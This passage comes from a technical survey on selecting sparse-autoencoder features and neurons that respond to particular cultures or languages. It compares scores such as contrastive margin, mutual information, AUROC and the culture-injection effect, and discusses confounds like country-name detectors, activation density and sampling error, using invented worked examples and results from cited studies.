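The rule also casts doubt on some descriptions of the 540 features. GPT-4.1 described one Thai feature as responding to the word "Thailand" and two Korean features as concerning King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Yet each of these features fires on more than a tenth of the tokens in its language and in nearly every example, most of which can't be about those subjects. GPT-4.1 wrote its descriptions from the 40 examples that activated a feature most strongly, so the descriptions may cover only what activates these features most, even if the features respond to Thai or Korean in general.

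### The margin over the runner-up

Zhao and colleagues proposed a score that deals directly with the single strong rival. They call it Contrastive Activation Margin, or ConAct, and define it as the highest firing rate in any group minus the second highest:

$$m = p^{(1)} - p^{(2)}$$

The margin counts only for a feature's top group, so no feature can appear on two groups' lists. F2 fires equally often on China and Japan, so it scores 0. If the study added ten countries on which F2 never fires, its margin would still be 0, but its mean-difference score would rise from 3.33 to 4.62. F4 scores only 0.05 because the margin cannot exceed the firing rate, so rare features need no separate filter.

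The margin does not measure exclusivity alone. A feature that fires on 90% of China's texts and 60% of Japan's has a margin of 0.3, so it ranks above one that fires on 20% of China's texts and nowhere else, which has a margin of 0.2. Because the margin uses only firing rates, F3 scores 0 despite its higher activations on China's texts.

The margin also depends heavily on the most similar group in the comparison set. Khanuja and colleagues' list of countries includes the United Kingdom, England and Scotland, so a feature for British life that fires equally often on texts about all three has a margin of 0 and drops out of all three countries' feature lists. Merging related groups prevents this. Zhao and colleagues started with 39 country-language pairs and merged the six Indian pairs, the four Indonesian pairs and the seven Spanish-speaking countries into one group each, which left 25 groups.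 They kept two Ethiopian groups, Amharic and Oromo, separate, so a unit that responds to Ethiopia in general would still get a low margin.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about a text's label. Khanuja and colleagues used it to find cultural features and wrote it as

$$I(A_j; C) = \sum_{a,\,c} P(a, c) \log \frac{P(a, c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

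Here $A_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on a text, $C$ is the text's country, and the sum runs over all combinations of an activation value $a$ and a country $c$. If activation and country are unrelated, $P(a,c)$ equals $P(a)P(c)$, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits.

The table treats activation as binary, so a feature either fires on a text or doesn't. Mutual information is then the uncertainty about firing minus the uncertainty that remains once the country is known. F1 fires on one text in eight, so its uncertainty is 0.54 bits. Once the country is known, the uncertainty is one bit for China, where F1 fires on half the texts, and zero for the other countries, which averages to 0.25 bits. F1's mutual information is therefore 0.29 bits. F2 fires on a quarter of all texts, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits, of which 0.50 bits remain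 once the country is known. Its mutual information is 0.31 bits.

The regional F2 therefore scores higher than F1, which fires only for China. When F1 fires, it identifies the exact country, but it rarely fires. F2 fires twice as often, and each time it rules out two of the four countries.

This happens because the label has four values. With only two labels, "China" and "other", F1 stays at 0.29 bits and F2 drops to 0.07. Two labels are better for finding features of one target country, while the full list suits finding features that help to tell all the countries apart.

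Khanuja and colleagues used all 22 countries. With equal numbers of texts per country, a feature that fired on every text about one country and no others would score 0.27 bits. A feature that fired on every text about four countries and no others would score 0.68 bits, and one that covered 11 countries would score 1 bit. Their ranking is therefore more likely to favour regional features than national ones. It also doesn't distinguish firing from not firing, so a feature that fired for every country except four would also score 0.68 bits.

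The result also depends on whether researchers use the strength of activations or only whether a feature fired. F3 fires on every text, so the fact that it fired gives no information, but its strength, 45 or 40, gives 0.81 bits, the same as for F5. Khanuja and colleagues used the activations themselves, but they don't explain how they grouped these continuous numbers into the values that the formula sums over.

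### Shared and country-unique features

Khanuja and colleagues ranked the features from all layers together and kept the highest-ranked ones until these accounted for a tenth of the total mutual information. The lower-ranked features in such a selection vary with the dataset.

Mutual information doesn't show which country a feature is associated with, so they also used a mean-difference score. For each country, they took the difference between a feature's mean activation there and its average over all countries, and weighted it by the feature's mutual information. They counted a feature as shared if it was in the top 50 for at least three countries.

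The table gives examples from Gemma 2 9B. The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written explanations of features.

| Feature | Countries | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 22:6129 | China, Japan, South Korea, Thailand | References to Asian ethnicity |
| 24:5526 | China, Japan, South Korea, Thailand | Places in China |
| 27:9710 | England, Scotland, Ireland, United Kingdom | British culture |
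| 16:12833 | France, Germany, Italy, Spain | European nationalities |
| 38:10325 | Greece, Italy, Spain, Turkey | Olives and olive oil |
| 33:5320 | 18 of the 22, most strongly England, China and Turkey | Tea |
| 35:7065 | India | Indian culture and cuisine |
| 39:2895 | Japan | Governance in Japan |
| 37:4570 | Russia | Sanctions and international relations |

The olive and tea features support the method because they follow patterns of farming and consumption that could not come from a list of country names. The East Asian group is less convincing, because a feature for places in China ranks near the top for Thailand and South Korea, perhaps only because it is more active for them than for the European countries that make up much of the comparison set. The Russian example reflects what people write about Russia, as Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge when they contrast it with the culture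 and food that dominate the features of European countries.

The label "country-unique" also doesn't guarantee that a feature is specific to one country. The published catalogue lists feature 39:4317, for places and people in China, both as unique to China and as shared by the four East Asian countries. It lists 38:15014, a feature for Islam, as unique to both Turkey and Egypt. A feature must rank high for at least three countries to count as shared, but one that ranks high for two isn't unique to either. An exclusivity score such as the margin would have revealed both cases.

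Khanuja and colleagues also report features with unusually low activation for some countries. Feature 37:3658, for British people and institutions, is far below average on East Asian texts, and features for Chinese places are far below average on European ones. They conclude that the model represents cultural identity partly through the absence of features from distant cultures. The averages alone don't support this. Differences from an average sum to zero, so a feature that responds strongly to British texts must be below average for some other group. The same pattern would appear if the feature were simply inactive on every text unrelated to Britain.

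### The chance of ranking a pair of texts correctly

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single feature, it is the chance that a randomly chosen text about the target has a higher activation than a randomly chosen text about another group, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the feature is no better than guessing, and 1 means every text about the target has a higher activation than every text about another group.

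F1 has a higher activation on the China text half the time, when it fires, and ties otherwise, so its AUROC is 0.5 plus half of 0.5, or 0.75. F4 ties 95% of the time, so its AUROC is only 0.53. Both features fire only on texts about China, but neither identifies those texts reliably.

F3 has a perfect AUROC of 1 because 45 is always higher than 40. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so the size of this gap makes no difference. If F3's activations instead varied within each group, following a bell curve around each mean with a standard deviation of 10, its AUROC would fall to 0.64. Its mean-difference score would stay at 5 because, unlike AUROC, it doesn't reflect how much the groups overlap.

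AUROC also requires no decision about when a feature counts as active. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of classifiers built on autoencoder features, uses it for the similar reason that the result doesn't depend on a classifier's threshold. The study selects features by a different score, the absolute difference between their means in two classes. *VFUSE* (2026) applies AUROC to single features to search protein models for signs of virulence. It computes the value for each of 12,288 features and corrects its significance tests for multiple comparisons.

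When there are many groups, those with more texts count for more in the score unless the researcher balances them, because a random text from the comparison set is more likely to come from them. A close rival also has little effect on the score when the comparison set contains many unrelated groups. With Japan and 12 silent countries in the comparison set, F2 would have an AUROC of 0.73, almost as high as F1's 0.75.

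### A comparison on neurons

Zhao and colleagues compared several of these scores on three models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They selected neurons, not autoencoder features. They used the English translation of CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures from different cultures.

The study used about half of the questions, 5,178, to record how often each neuron had a positive activation, counting only questions that the model answered correctly. For each of the 25 cultures, it then selected 1% of the neurons by each method, set their activations to zero and ran the model on the other 5,196 questions. A good selection should lower accuracy on the culture it was made for without changing accuracy on the others.

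The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points. "Own" means the culture for which the researchers selected the neurons. The random selection was the same for every culture, so it has only one value per model.

| Selection by | Qwen, own | Qwen, others | Pangea, own | Pangea, others | LLaVA, own | LLaVA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.19 | – | 1.02 | – | −0.50 | – |
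| Firing rate | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.89 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.61 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Deviation from the mean rate | −4.64 | −1.31 | −4.20 | −1.34 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| Margin | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.33 | −0.72 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

The margin did best in Qwen and Pangea, where it caused the largest loss on the target culture and about half as much damage to other cultures as the deviation from the mean. In LLaVA, the deviation produced a slightly larger gap between the loss on the target culture and the loss on others (0.93 points, against 0.76 for the margin), but both effects were small.

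Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers changed, whether or not they had been correct. By this measure, the margin had the largest gap between own and other cultures in all three models, at 8.36 points in Qwen, 5.65 in Pangea and 1.95 in LLaVA. The deviation was second in each model, at 6.07, 4.75 and 1.18 points.

They had expected the margin to help most in models whose neurons vary widely between cultures. In LLaVA, only 0.03% of neurons have a standard deviation across cultures above their mean, compared with roughly a tenth in the other two models. The results fit this expectation but support it only weakly, because the two models whose results favour the margin are closely related. Pangea's language component comes from Qwen2, the direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL.

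Selecting by firing rate alone failed because it doesn't compare cultures. Neurons that fire all the time rank highest for every culture, so the lists are likely to be nearly the same, and removing the neurons on one list has much the same effect as removing those on another. Entropy did poorly for a similar reason, because Zhao and colleagues used it only to narrow down the candidates and then chose among them by firing rate for each culture. The test therefore shows that this combination works badly on neurons, but not how entropy would do with a better second step.

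The margin also had a structural advantage. It assigns each neuron to only one culture, so its 25 lists can't overlap, which by itself should limit the damage to other cultures. The deviation allows overlaps and ignores the sign. A fairer comparison would have kept the sign and assigned each neuron to the culture with its highest deviation.

The ranking may not hold for autoencoder features, which fire far more rarely than neurons. If a feature fires at rate $p$ in one of $K$ groups and never in the others, its margin is $p$ and its deviation from the mean rate is $p(1 - 1/K)$, so both scores rank such features in the same order. The two scores rank features differently only when some of them fire in several groups. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test the mean-difference score, normalised contrast, mutual information or AUROC.

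### Choosing a score

Normalised contrast and entropy measure exclusivity, which is whether a feature responds only to the target group. They are the right choice for a researcher who wants to call something a Greek feature, provided that a minimum firing rate removes features that fire only once or twice. The margin combines exclusivity with how often the feature fires, and of these scores it most heavily penalises features that also respond to closely related groups.

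AUROC and mutual information measure discriminability, or how well a feature's activation predicts a text's group, so they suit classifier design. AUROC or two-label mutual information is appropriate for a single target group. Mutual information over the full list of groups also gives high scores to features that pick out a region.

The mean-difference score measures strength, which is how much the feature contributes to the average shift towards the target group. This matters for steering. A strong feature can still be poor at discriminating between groups. F4, for example, ties for first by strength, but its AUROC is barely better than chance.

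If researchers publish a feature's firing rate and mean activation for every group, readers can calculate most of these scores themselves. The exceptions are AUROC and any version of mutual information that accounts for activation strength, which require the activations on individual texts.

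## What else can produce a high score

Every score so far compares texts with different labels, and texts about China differ from texts about Greece in more than culture. The texts about China contain the word "China", the two sets may cover different topics, and different people or machines may have written them. A feature that responds to any of these differences can rank high for China, so each difference needs its own control.

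### The culture-injection effect

Zou and colleagues pair the mean-difference score ν with the culture-injection effect, written Δ (delta):

$$\Delta_s^C = \mu_s^C - \mu_s^{\text{w/o }C}$$

Here $\mu_s^C$ is the mean activation of feature $s$ on prompts that name culture $C$, and $\mu_s^{\text{w/o }C}$ is its mean activation on the same prompts with the name removed. They added Δ to rule out features that respond to a question's topic or format. They count a feature as culture-selective if both scores are large and positive.

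The table shows invented means for four features, with China as the target.

| The feature responds to | China prompts | Other countries' prompts | China prompts without the name | ν | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Any country's name | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The word "China" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chinese culture | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The sport feature has a positive ν because the China set contains more questions about sport. Its Δ is zero because the questions are still about sport when the name is removed. The feature for country names has a large Δ but a ν of zero. Using both scores rules out these two features, but a detector of the word "China" gets the same scores as a feature for Chinese culture. Δ controls for the topic but not the name, because only the name changes between the two sets of prompts.

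Zou and colleagues found that the largest Δ values at layer 30 were about the same size for every culture but belonged to different features. They take this as a sign that the model separates cultures by which features respond rather than how strongly. Name detectors, one per country and all about equally strong, would produce the same result.

Using Δ also assumes that a prompt without a country is culturally neutral. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. It compared each model's internal vectors, at the point where the answer begins, for everyday situations with and without a sentence naming the country. Of 75 countries, naming the United States changed the vector least in all three models, and naming the other English-speaking countries changed it less than naming most countries did. The models seem to default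 to something close to the United States when no country is given. Khanuja and colleagues found a similar default in what Gemma 2 9B writes. When the prompt gave no cultural cue, 33.1% of its responses were closest to their profile of the United States and 26.9% to that of the United Kingdom.

A feature for American life could therefore already be active before anyone names the United States. If its mean rose from 7 to 9 with the name, its Δ would be 2, while an equally strong Greek feature that rose from 0 to 9 would have a Δ of 9. It's unclear how large this bias is in practice, because Arif and colleagues measured whole vectors, not single features. The similar Δ values at layer 30 suggest that it's small for the top features there.

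### The same question in other words

Zou and colleagues also tested whether the top features depend on wording. They ranked the features separately for each of a question's five paraphrases and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The lists for paraphrases of one statement overlapped more than lists for unrelated statements about different cultures. The researchers give no figure for the difference, but conclude that the features respond to meaning rather than particular words.

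The paraphrases can't support that conclusion if they all contain the country's name, as the published examples do. "What is the most famous traditional sport in" a given country becomes "What is the most renowned traditional sport in" the same country. ChatGPT was told to keep the meaning the same, and removing "China" from a question about Chinese sport would change it. A feature that detects the word "China" would therefore appear on all five lists but not on the lists for statements about other cultures, so the overlap would exceed the baseline, as Zou and colleagues found.

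The baseline is also too easy to beat because it changes both the country and the subject. Comparing the question about Chinese sport with the same question about Greek sport would show how much of the overlap comes from the subject, and comparing it with a question about Chinese weddings would show how much comes from China. Neither comparison would show whether the features respond to China as a topic or only to its name.

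A second test compared questions with cloze items, which are sentences with a blank to fill in. In the early layers, the lists of top features for one culture in the two formats overlapped less than the lists for different cultures in the same format, so the top features mainly reflected the format. This reversed around layer 19. In the last layers, the two lists for a culture had a similarity of about 25%, while the baseline stayed below 10%.

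For two lists of five features, 25% means two shared features, because the lists then contain eight different features and 2/8 is 0.25. A similarity below 10% means less than one shared feature on average. The paper's text refers to the top five features, but the chart's caption refers to the top ten. With ten, 25% would mean four shared features, which is the same proportion of each list. Zou and colleagues call this overlap highly non-trivial because there are 32,768 features to choose from. But that only compares it with random choice, and any features that respond reliably to something in both formats would overlap more than randomly chosen ones.

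The country's name is in both formats too, so a name detector could again account for the overlap. Whether the early layers count against this may depend on which token the researchers used, which the paper doesn't state. If they included the name itself, a feature for the word "China" should be on both lists from the start. If they used only the last token of each prompt, the early layers would mostly reflect a question mark or a blank, because attention would not yet have carried information about the country there from the name. The change around layer 19 could then mark the arrival of that information and not the formation of an abstract concept. Repeating the test with max pooling would help settle this, because the maximum includes the activation on the name at every layer.

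### Separating the name from the content

To find out whether a feature responds to a name or to what the name stands for, researchers need texts that contain one without the other. This gives four kinds of text:

| | Cultural content | No cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | In China, families share mooncakes under the autumn moon. | The committee will hold its next meeting in China. |
| **No name** | Families share mooncakes under the autumn moon. | The committee will hold its next meeting in June. |

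The next table gives invented mean activations for four features on many such texts. The name effect is the change in activation from adding the name, averaged over texts with and without cultural content. The content effect is the change from adding the cultural content, averaged over texts with and without the name.

| Feature | Name and content | Content only | Name only | Neither | Name effect | Content effect |
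|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name detector | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Mooncake feature | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| General China feature | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Fires only on both together | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The name detector and the mooncake feature are now easy to tell apart. The last two features have similar averages, but only the general China feature responds to Chinese content when the name is absent. This makes the content-only texts the most useful of the four kinds.

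The table also shows a worse problem with Δ. On texts with cultural content, Δ is the first column minus the second, which gives 10 for the name detector, 0 for the mooncake feature, 2 for the general China feature and 9 for the last one. Requiring a high Δ would keep the name detector and discard the features that respond to Chinese content even without the name. The problem is milder on the template questions, because a question about a country's most famous sport contains almost no cultural content once the name is removed.

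Four cells for one country aren't enough, though, because a feature for festival food of any kind could have the same values as the mooncake feature. The researchers would also need matching texts for other countries. They could then calculate ν from the content-only texts alone.

Arif and colleagues built a dataset, CultureLens, that comes close to this design. It has 9,261 situations from 75 countries, based on the country profiles of the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party. The prompt can add that this takes place in Indonesia, that people don't open gifts immediately, both facts or neither. The table shows how often the models' freely written advice fitted the documented norm, in percent:

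| Model | Neither | Country only | Norm only | Country and norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 58.2 | 76.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 51.9 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 95.5 |

The name and the norm each improve the advice, and together they improve it further. These results describe answers, so they don't show which features respond to the name or the norm, but anyone could run the same prompts through an autoencoder. The norms are weaker evidence of a country than mooncakes are, since people in many places wait to open presents. The "neither" prompts also have cultural content, because each situation was written to fit a norm.

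CultureLens also has prompts that name a country and state a false norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts at once. A name detector should respond equally to the true and false versions, while a feature that combines the name with knowledge of the country might not. Arif and colleagues looked for this difference in the whole vector. They isolated the part that separates false from true norms only when the prompt names the country, and used it to predict whether the model would resist the false norm. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.731 for Qwen but only 0.575 for Llama and Gemma. The signal is present in all three models but weak in Llama and Gemma, and it may be hard to find in any single feature.

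### A French noun after a Spanish phrase

Deng and colleagues found evidence that language features do more than detect words. They used GPT-4o to write short sentences that each end in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages, so a Spanish sentence might end in a French or Korean word. They measured how strongly the language features responded to the noun, both after the Spanish words and alone.

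At every layer of Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was weak on French and Korean nouns standing alone. It was stronger when the same nouns followed a Spanish phrase, though still weaker than on Spanish nouns. The French and Korean features became weaker on nouns in their own languages when those nouns followed a Spanish phrase. Both changes were larger in the deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

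A feature that only detected particular tokens couldn't behave like this, because the noun is the same in both conditions. The change probably doesn't come simply from having text before the noun either, since that would make all three features rise or fall together, and the Spanish feature rose while the other two fell. The test is small, with five sentences per language and eight variants of each, but vocabulary alone can't easily explain the direction of the effect.

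The Spanish example doesn't show that culture features respond to more than specific words. The Spanish feature may be responding to Spanish words earlier in the sentence, which is acceptable for a language feature because those words are Spanish. Similarly, a Greek culture feature might become stronger on "lamb" after the word "Greece". It would be using context beyond the current token, but it would still depend on the name. A harder test is whether the feature responds to roast lamb and red eggs at Easter when nobody has mentioned Greece.

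### Assertions without country names

Khanuja and colleagues ran a test of this kind before they selected any features. They removed country names, nationalities and place names from their assertions, changing as little else as possible, so that "Canadian whisky" became "this whisky". They then trained a linear classifier for each layer of Gemma 2 9B to predict the country from the model's internal vectors.

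The best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%. F1 combines the share of a country's texts the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that country that are right, and macro-F1 is the average over countries. Random guessing among 22 countries would give about 4.5%. Many mistakes were between neighbouring or culturally related countries. Some assertions, such as one about the popularity of tea, fit several countries.

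So the model's vectors carry information about the country even without its name. But the classifier used the whole vector, so the result doesn't show that the features with the highest selectivity scores carry the same information. A vector could contain a strong signal from the name and many weak signals from the content, and the top-ranked features could reflect only the name.

Removing names also leaves in place other words that hint at the group, such as "gelato". The score was above 30% at every layer, even the earliest, where the model has done little more than look up the words. Vocabulary alone therefore probably accounts for more than half of the result. A classifier that uses only which words a text contains would be a direct comparison. Arif and colleagues included such a classifier when they predicted whether a model would resist a false norm, and their classifier based on the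 model's vectors scored 0.139 to 0.234 higher in AUROC.

The features that Khanuja and colleagues found are consistent with a mixture of name detectors and content detectors. In the early layers, feature 3:6007 responds to the word "Indian" and 1:2757 to "American", while features for cuisine, institutions and politics are mostly in layers 33 to 41. In Gemma 2 2B, adding assertions without names removed nearly all the selected features from layer 0. It also raised the share of selected features in each of layers 16 to 24, from 1.7–2.9% to 5.0–7.1%. However, the final selection also used the original assertions, so name detectors could still score well. Recalculating each feature's score on only the name-free assertions would identify them.

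### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

A more direct test is to insert the suspected trigger into a text unrelated to the group. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such features the way researchers find group features, by comparing activations on texts with and without reasoning.

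In one study, researchers took 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum activation on each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's mean on the two sets of texts divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. For each of these features, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the ordinary texts. They repeated this in 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

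Depending on the configuration, the inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the features, counting weak responses with a rise of only 0.2 standard deviations. In the configurations with Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek-trained version of Llama, 23% to 66% of the features had a large response, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Selecting features by AUROC or by the ratio of their firing frequencies gave similar results, so changing the score doesn't solve the problem.

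Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that hadn't responded to the inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it, and rephrased reasoning texts so that they shouldn't activate it. Enough of these texts worked as intended that none of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". The standard was very strict, though, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a search that persistent would probably find some for almost any feature. Ma and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out features that mix such phrases with reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

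They give a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. Suppose a vector contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction, while the rest of the behaviour varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. If the directions are at right angles, the L1 sparsity penalty shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

For example, suppose the cue has size 3, the varying part has size 0.3 in each of 100 directions, and $\lambda$ is 1. Both parts have the same squared length, since $3^2 = 9$ and $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$. The penalty reduces the cue to 2.5 but removes all 100 smaller components, so the autoencoder represents only the cue even though both parts were equally large. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version in which the varying part is random, and a similar result for TopK autoencoders. They present the proof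 only as motivation for the experiments, because it assumes the right directions are already known and does not cover how training finds them.

A country's name resembles the cue because it stays the same in every text, while the content ranges from food to courts. If this argument is right, there should be a clear feature for "China" and separate features for everything else about the country, and the name feature should be near the top of any ranking based on texts that include the name.

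The standard for reasoning features doesn't fully apply to cultural ones. A mooncake feature would fail it, because inserting "mooncake" into a text about tax would activate the feature. But mooncakes are part of Chinese culture, whereas "wait" isn't reasoning, so the feature should respond to the word. Researchers should insert the culture's name and the content words separately. A feature that responds only to "China" is a name detector, one that responds to a single food is narrow, and one that responds to many unrelated Chinese things is a better candidate for a general feature. Researchers should also run the test on features known to be genuine, to check that it can pass them.

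### Languages that activate more features

A group can also get high scores because its texts activate more features of every kind. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes an extreme case in Tiny Aya, a small model built for more than 70 languages. On the same FLORES sentences in each language, an autoencoder with 16,384 features had about 645 active on an average Irish token, 398 on a Welsh one, 143 on an English one and 90 on a Gujarati one.

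The average feature therefore fires on 3.9% of Irish tokens but only 0.5% of Gujarati tokens. If its activation is 2 whenever it fires, its mean is about 0.08 in Irish and 0.01 in Gujarati. So the average feature has a higher ν for Irish even if no feature is specific to a language. A minimum firing rate is also easier to meet in Irish.

Scores based on shares of firing have the same problem. Suppose a study covers only Irish, English and Gujarati, and a feature fires in each in proportion to that language's total. Irish then accounts for 73% of the feature's firing, and the feature's entropy corresponds to 2.1 languages instead of three. The feature would have counted as Irish-specific under Cohere Labs' initial criterion, which required at least 60% of a feature's firing to be in one language. Comparing 61 languages weakens the effect, but 752 of the 941 language-specific features were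 still specific to Irish.

To correct for this, the researchers adjusted the firing rates so that their total across all features was the same for each language. One way to do this is to divide a feature's firing rate in each language by the average number of features active per token in that language. The invented feature then has equal values in all three languages. After the correction, 226 features in Tiny Aya's main version counted as language-specific, and 93 of them were still specific to Irish.

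Whether this correction is right depends on why Irish activates so many features, which Cohere Labs can't explain. The correction removes an artefact if the autoencoder merely uses many weak features to rebuild Irish vectors, but if the model really has more features for Irish, it hides some of them. Differences in how the model splits words don't seem to explain the general pattern, because languages whose words are split into more pieces had, if anything, slightly fewer active features per token (rank correlation of −0.16). Cohere Labs don't entirely rule out this explanation for Irish.

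This gap can arise in a JumpReLU autoencoder, but not in a TopK autoencoder such as the one Andrylie and colleagues used. Researchers using JumpReLU can count the active features per token for each group before they compare scores. When they compare cultures using max pooling, it makes more sense to count active features per text, because a longer text gives more features a chance to activate.

### What the country label stands for

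Even a feature that passes all these tests is linked only to the label, which may not match the culture. Khanuja and colleagues use countries to represent cultures and acknowledge that this obscures differences within a country. If 30 of the 200 assertions about India concerned Punjabi weddings, a feature for Punjabi weddings could rank high for India while staying inactive on the other 170. Their method works with any labels, so regional labels would reveal this if there were enough texts for each region.

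The overlapping British labels lower the selectivity of British features but affect the classifier much less. A classifier that recognised every other country perfectly but couldn't tell England, Scotland and the United Kingdom apart would get an F1 of about one third on each of the three. Its macro-F1 would still be 91%, so the overlap explains little of the gap between the actual classifier's 53.2% and a perfect score.

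When all the prompts are in English, a feature may be responding to a culture or only to the way people write about it in English. A researcher could translate the statements about Greece into Greek and see whether the same features respond. If they did, that would be good evidence that the features don't depend on English wording. A lack of response would be harder to interpret, because the autoencoder may have few features for Greek text.

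High scores could also come from the assertions GPT-4.1 wrote. It may have chosen different subjects for each country, so a feature could reflect what GPT-4.1 associates with Thailand, which may be a stereotype. A feature for GPT-4.1's general style wouldn't favour any one country, because each has about the same number of assertions. Human raters can check for some stereotypes. Arif and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write their situations and had three people rate samples for how well they reflected the documented norm. The average score was 4.79 out of 5. But the raters compared the situations with the Cultural Atlas, so this check would miss any stereotype in the Atlas itself.

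In the data of Khanuja and colleagues, authorship is also confounded with the presence of names, because only the original assertions, which come from existing texts, name the country. A feature that scores high only on those could be responding to the name, to their style or to the familiar subjects that GPT-4.1 had to avoid. A better comparison is between the original assertions and the versions without names that the researchers made for their classifier, since the two differ little except in the name.

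## Cut-offs, sampling error and the stability of rankings

Even with well-chosen texts, a score only ranks the features. Researchers still have to decide how many to keep, and a different sample of texts might have produced a different ranking.

### Choosing where the list ends

The simplest rule keeps the same number of features for every group. Deng and colleagues used the top two for each language, and *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* used three. Zou and colleagues used between one and ten for each culture, depending on the experiment. This rule gives every group a full list, even if only one of the features is selective for that group.

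With a threshold, such as SAE-LAPE's minimum firing rates, the length of the list depends on the data.

Khanuja and colleagues used a third rule, which takes features from the top of the ranking until they hold a tenth of the total mutual information. Their appendix on settings describes this as taking the top 10% of features, which is a different rule. Suppose 10 features have 0.5 bits each and another 990 have 0.005 bits each. The total is 9.95 bits, so two features are enough to hold a tenth of it. The top 10% would be 100 features, 90 of them nearly uninformative.

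The share rule also depends on features that nobody wants to select. A feature that fires on one of the 4,334 assertions gets about 0.001 bits, because that text has a country. Thousands of such features raise the total, so it takes more features to reach a tenth of it. A wider autoencoder could therefore produce a longer list without containing any more information about culture.

Deng and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both found that scores fall steeply after the first few ranks. Zou and colleagues stopped at ten because mean activations beyond that point are typically below 1, which they consider negligible. They also found that longer lists are less stable, with less overlap between the lists for questions and for fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same culture. When many features have nearly equal scores, small changes in the texts can reorder them.

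### Combining ν and Δ

For steering, Zou and colleagues chose features by "joint scores" of the mean-difference score ν and the culture-injection effect Δ. They give no formula for the joint score, no minimum for either part, and no number of features. The choice of formula can decide which feature comes first, as three invented features show:

| Feature | ν | Δ | Sum | Product | Smaller of the two |
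|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 | 4 |

Ranking by the sum of the two scores puts P first, the product puts R first, and the smaller score puts Q first. Using the smaller score comes closest to the paper's description, in which both scores must be large.

The paper isn't consistent about how it ranks features either. It ranks them by the culture-specificity score ν when it tests paraphrases, but describes the features it ablates as those with the highest activation magnitudes. Those features may not have a high ν.

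### Sampling error

A standard error is the typical distance between a score from a sample and the score that unlimited texts of the same kind would give. With $n$ independent texts per group, the standard error of ν is

$$SE(\nu) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_L^2}{n} + \frac{1}{(K-1)^2}\sum_{I \neq L}\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation over the target group's texts and $\sigma_I$ is the same for another group. If a feature has activation $a$ on a share $p$ of texts and zero on the rest, its standard deviation is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

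In the worked example, F1 (10 on half of China's texts) and F4 (100 on 5% of them) tie at a ν of 5. Neither fires for the other countries, so only the first term counts. With 100 texts per country, the standard errors are

$$\text{F1: } \frac{10\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.5 \qquad \text{F4: } \frac{100\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 2.2$$

F1's score is between 4 and 6 in about 96% of samples. F4's score is the number of sampled China texts on which it fires, which is three or fewer in about a quarter of samples and seven or more in nearly another quarter.

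Rare, intense features therefore move up and down the ranking by chance, and if there are many of them, some will score high. Suppose a layer has one feature like F1 and 20 independent features like F4. In over 99% of samples, at least one of the 20 will score 7 or more, while F1 will almost never score that high. The top feature would nearly always be a rare one, and it would change from sample to sample.

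Adding more texts reduces the standard error, but slowly. Zou and colleagues have 1,500 questions per culture, which would reduce F4's standard error to about 0.6 if the questions were independent. They say that 50 annotated examples per culture are enough to find effective steering directions. With 50 examples, F4's standard error would be 3.1. Paraphrases of one question and tokens of one sentence don't count as new texts, because they share a subject.

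Rare features can also be less reliable on any single text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In wide TopK autoencoders, rare features stayed active less often, because their activations often lie close to the cut-off between kept and discarded values. A slight change in wording can push these activations below the cut-off.

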